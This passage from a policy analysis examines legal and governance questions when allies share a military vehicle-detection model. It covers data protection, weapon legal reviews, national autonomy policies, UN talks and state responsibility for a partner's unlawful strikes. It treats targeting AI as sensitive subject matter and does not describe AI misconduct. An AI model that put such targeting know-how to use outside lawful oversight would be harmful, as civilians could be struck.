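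The partners could avoid this by keeping a separate civilian version, trained only on images whose origin they can disclose. They would then have two detectors to test and correct.

### Data protection and military images

Pictures of vehicles can be personal data, which EU law defines as information about an identified or identifiable person. A number plate identifies someone, and a car parked outside a known address may too, but a vehicle's roof seen from 60 metres rarely does.

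The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover activities outside EU law, such as national security, and countries have filled that gap differently:

- Germany extends the GDPR's rules to its federal bodies' activities outside EU law, unless a particular statute provides otherwise. It also allows them to send personal data abroad for urgent reasons of defence.
- The United Kingdom applies its own version of the GDPR to the armed forces, but lifts many of the duties where national security or defence requires it. The ministry still needs a lawful basis for using the data.
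- The United States has no general equivalent. Its Privacy Act of 1974 protects citizens and permanent residents, and mainly covers records that agencies look up by a name or other identifier. A folder of drone footage sorted by date would usually fall outside it.

A could therefore lawfully collect a set of images that it would be illegal for B to copy. Like the AI Act's exemption, these exemptions also depend on purpose. A separate EU directive covers police work, and a company that photographs streets and sells the pictures must follow the ordinary GDPR even if an army buys them.

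Receiving only the weights does not always avoid the problem. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its anonymity depends on how likely someone is to extract the data. A's leakage test is useful evidence of that likelihood, but blurring plates and faces before training is simpler and should reduce a vehicle detector's accuracy only slightly.

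### Reviewing the detector as a weapon

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties, including the United Kingdom, Australia, France and Ukraine, but the United States and Turkey are not.

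A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at military targets and limit its effects as the law requires. For a detector that guides strikes, most of the work concerns the last question. The treaty that requires the review does not set a procedure for it or require states to publish their findings.

C cannot simply adopt A's review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, advises states that buy a weapon to carry out their own review. The two countries may have joined different treaties, and C may plan to use the weapon differently.

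Since 1974, Pentagon policy has required department lawyers to check new weapons against the laws of war that bind the United States. The lawyers need not apply rules found only in Additional Protocol I, so an American approval may leave open a question that a British reviewer has to answer. C may also not see the reasoning behind the approval. When asked about reviews of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon said it could not comment on any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

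It is unsettled whether software that finds targets is itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. C can leave this unresolved and, once the detector guides strikes, review the drone, detector, munition and operator's role together, because whether the attack is lawful depends on how they work in combination.

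#### When retraining calls for a new review

The ICRC's guidance also calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon it has already reviewed. Fine-tuning can change all 50 million weights, so a strict reading would require a new legal review of every version. If a full review takes four months and a new version arrives every six months, C could use each version for only two months before the next one arrived.

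A more workable test is to check what has changed in how the model is used. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*, a 2024 paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts that the think tank CNAS summarises, recommends repeating the hazard analysis before a military AI system enters a new operational context, and designing tests so that lawyers can use the results. The entries below apply that approach to the detector, though a national authority might be stricter.

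| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Compressing the weights | Repeat the tests and confirm that the results stay within the approved limits |
| More images of the same vehicles and terrain | The same |
| Moving from desert to forest | New tests there, then a short legal check |
| Adding a type of vehicle that C may attack | New review of that target type |
| Moving from surveillance to strikes | Full review |
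| Removing the operator's decision to attack | Full review |

C's reviewers could approve the detector with set limits, such as a maximum rate of mistaking civilian trucks for military ones. A new version would then need only tests showing that it stays within those limits. This would work for a model that retrains during a flight, as partners tried at Upavon, only if C could run the tests before the drone used the new weights to attack.

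### How national policies differ

Each country adds its own policy to the law. The table compares three of these policies, and its entries on strikes apply to a detector that guides a lethal weapon.

| | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | JSP 936, Part 1, November 2024 | Ministerial policy and a 2021 opinion of the defence ethics committee |
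| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI across defence | Autonomy in lethal weapons |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | "Context-appropriate" involvement, under a 2022 policy | People set the mission and its limits; no fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| Detector on an unarmed drone | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Detector that guides strikes | Legal review, plus senior review if the weapon selects targets itself, with some exceptions | Ethical risk assessment and Article 36 review | Human command and Article 36 review |

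The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* separates weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive that approval if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

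The directive is more permissive than its reputation suggests. Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon system and did not cover science and technology work. An American laboratory could therefore experiment with C's idea long before it needed approval under the directive.

The 2023 rules may also be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to issue an update by 3 September and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for revising the existing definitions rather than replacing them. An assessor should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 rules.

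A country's practice can also change without a new directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that describes possible future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine is about a possible future. But if A agreed to share its detector because of how C fights today, A needs to know about such a change before C acts on it.

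JSP 936 is broader than the American directive and applies to the detector earlier. This British directive requires people working in defence to assess the ethical risks of an AI project, assign responsibility for the project and manage those risks throughout its life. Britain would therefore need paperwork for the surveillance version that the American directive does not require. France's distinction matters later, when C decides how much to leave to the drone. The French ethics committee accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders keep control of the mission and its rules.

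#### NATO's principles

NATO members agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability, which includes being able to switch a system off; and bias mitigation. The principles are a political commitment, so NATO cannot fine a member that ignores them, and no court can apply them as a treaty.

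The principles still give partners a common set of questions. Under "traceability", for instance, C can ask B for the training record. But two members can endorse "governability" and still disagree about whether one operator may supervise 20 attacking drones. GLOBSEC US Foundation proposes "responsibility by design" as a common baseline for NATO and the EU, and warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between their approaches to defence AI. For a repository, agreed test limits would do more to prevent such decoupling than another list of principles.

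### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. They did agree to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

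A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. A month earlier, 163 states had supported such a mandate in a UN General Assembly committee. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

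Allies disagreed over new rules for autonomous weapons. Belgium, a NATO member, and New Zealand, a member of Five Eyes, were among seven countries that proposed negotiating them. If the talks produce a treaty, some members of a repository may join it while others stay out, so the partners should agree now what happens to a shared model when one of them accepts a new ban. In the meantime, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others.

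### Responsibility for a partner's unlawful strike

If C's drones unlawfully attack a civilian convoy, C is responsible. A may be responsible too, for having helped.

The usual starting point is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed anything. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be unlawful for it to commit. A state is therefore not responsible under Article 16 for helping another breach a treaty that binds only the other state.

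Lawyers disagree about the first condition. The article mentions only knowledge, but the commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the unlawful act. Under that reading, A would rarely be responsible, because it shared the detector to help C find vehicles. Other lawyers hold that A need only know, or be practically certain, that C will use its help unlawfully. Some would treat deliberate ignorance the same way.

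Suppose C's drones attack two clearly marked ambulances using the detector, and A learns of it but still sends the next update. If responsibility requires intent, A is probably not responsible. If knowledge is enough, A's responsibility depends on how sure it was that C would do it again. A's help must also have contributed significantly to the attack, which would be harder to show if C could have achieved the same result with a public detector.

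#### The duty to ensure respect

Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for them. The ICRC reads this duty as covering other states' conduct too. It holds that A must not supply arms if it expects C to use them to violate the conventions, and that A must do what it reasonably can to prevent violations. These duties would apply even if A did not share C's intent. The United States rejects this reading and any general legal duty to make other states comply.

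A national court may apply yet another standard. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel from a regional warehouse in the Netherlands, because it found a clear risk of serious violations in Gaza. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the export licence and left the ban in place in the meantime. Like a model repository, the warehouse supplies several countries from one store. But stopping deliveries of spare parts can eventually ground an aircraft, whereas C's copy of the detector will keep working even if the repository stops supplying C.

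The repository's logs and incident reports may increase A's legal exposure, because A learns more from them about what C does. Asking for fewer records would be a poor defence if a court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and it would leave A less able to prevent harm. A should ask for reports of suspected unlawful use and decide in advance when it would suspend updates.

### From surveillance to strikes

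C's plan needs A's agreement first, because A approved only surveillance. If C goes ahead without it, C breaks its terms with A even if every strike is lawful. The plan also needs B's agreement if B set terms for the snow and forest version.

C then has to choose between two designs. In the first, the detector draws boxes on a screen, and an operator examines each vehicle and selects the target. In the second, the drone searches an area and attacks whatever the detector labels as a military truck. The American directive would treat the first as semi-autonomous and the second as autonomous. French policy would probably rule out the second if the drone could choose lethal targets outside a commander's control.

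The evidence that A and B collected for surveillance will not support either design without more testing. Suppose the detector correctly labels 90% of military trucks and wrongly labels 4% of civilian trucks as military:

| | Test images | A road in C's area |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 500 | 20 |
| Civilian trucks | 500 | 980 |
| Military trucks labelled military | 450 | 18 |
| Civilian trucks labelled military | 20 | about 39 |
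| Share of "military" labels that are right | 96% | about 32% |

The detector is the same in both columns, and only the traffic differs. An analyst can sort through 57 boxes and discard the mistakes, but a drone that attacked every box would hit about two civilian trucks for each military one.

An attack may be unlawful even if the detector labels the target correctly. An army truck may be carrying wounded soldiers, its crew may be surrendering, or civilians may be standing beside it. The detector was not trained to recognise any of this. C's reviewers would have to find out whether the operator can see these things on the video in time to act on them.

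For this detector, C should apply to A and B only for the first design. The request should state who selects each target, where the drones will fly, and how the detector performed on ordinary traffic in that area. A can then extend its approval to strikes on targets that an operator has selected and keep its ban on the second design.

### Remedies and their costs

The partners have four main ways to deal with such differences, and they can combine them.

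| Remedy | How it would work here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use conditions | A permits surveillance and operator-selected strikes | A can rarely check what C does |
| National caveats | Each country applies its own limits to its own drones | Commanders cannot assign every drone to every task |
| Strictest rule for all | Everyone follows the most restrictive member | One member can block a lawful use by the others |
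| Shared tests, separate approval | Partners pool evidence, and each decides for itself | Repeated legal work and disclosure of test results |

Conditions on use work best when they describe something an inspector could see, such as "an operator selects each target". "Responsible use" is too vague to enforce. A could try to add a technical lock that disables the detector outside approved missions, but anyone who holds the weights can remove it, and a faulty lock could fail in combat. Some recipients will refuse any lock. The White House memorandum tells American agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system their forces depend on. An allied government is neither a company nor an adversary, but A's contractor is a company, so a lock it ran would be hard to reconcile with that order.

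National caveats are limits that governments place on what their own forces may do in coalition operations. They let each country obey its own law without having to persuade the others. But if A, B and C each fly 20 drones and only C permits strikes, a coalition commander can use all 60 for surveillance but only 20 for attack. The commander also has to know whose rule applies when A's drone finds a truck and C's drone attacks it, since A may regard passing on the location as part of the strike.

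The strictest rule is the easiest to explain and check, but it becomes less practical as membership grows, because any new member might forbid strikes. If one did, C would probably keep its own detector outside the repository, where A would have no influence over it.

The best way to share the vehicle detector is to test it jointly and have each country approve it separately. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, shows that the United States already had suitable test agreements, including one with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Such agreements let countries exchange staff and use one another's test sites for a fee. She also warns that a system built on one country's legal and policy assumptions may be unusable for its partners, so C's lawyers should say before the tests begin what they need to know.

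Sharing tests could save a lot of money. In an illustrative case, a full set of field tests costs €2 million and a legal review €100,000, so three countries working separately would spend €6.3 million. If they shared the main tests, and each paid for its own legal review and €300,000 of extra tests in its own terrain, they would spend €3.2 million. Each country would still wait for its own reviewers, and A might have to show C where its detector fails.

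A few use conditions should supplement the shared tests. The most useful would require an operator to select each target, ban any use that A and B have not approved, and require C to report suspected violations and any planned change in the operator's role. C's ministry would then approve the strike system under its own law, and keep the surveillance version on the drones until it did.
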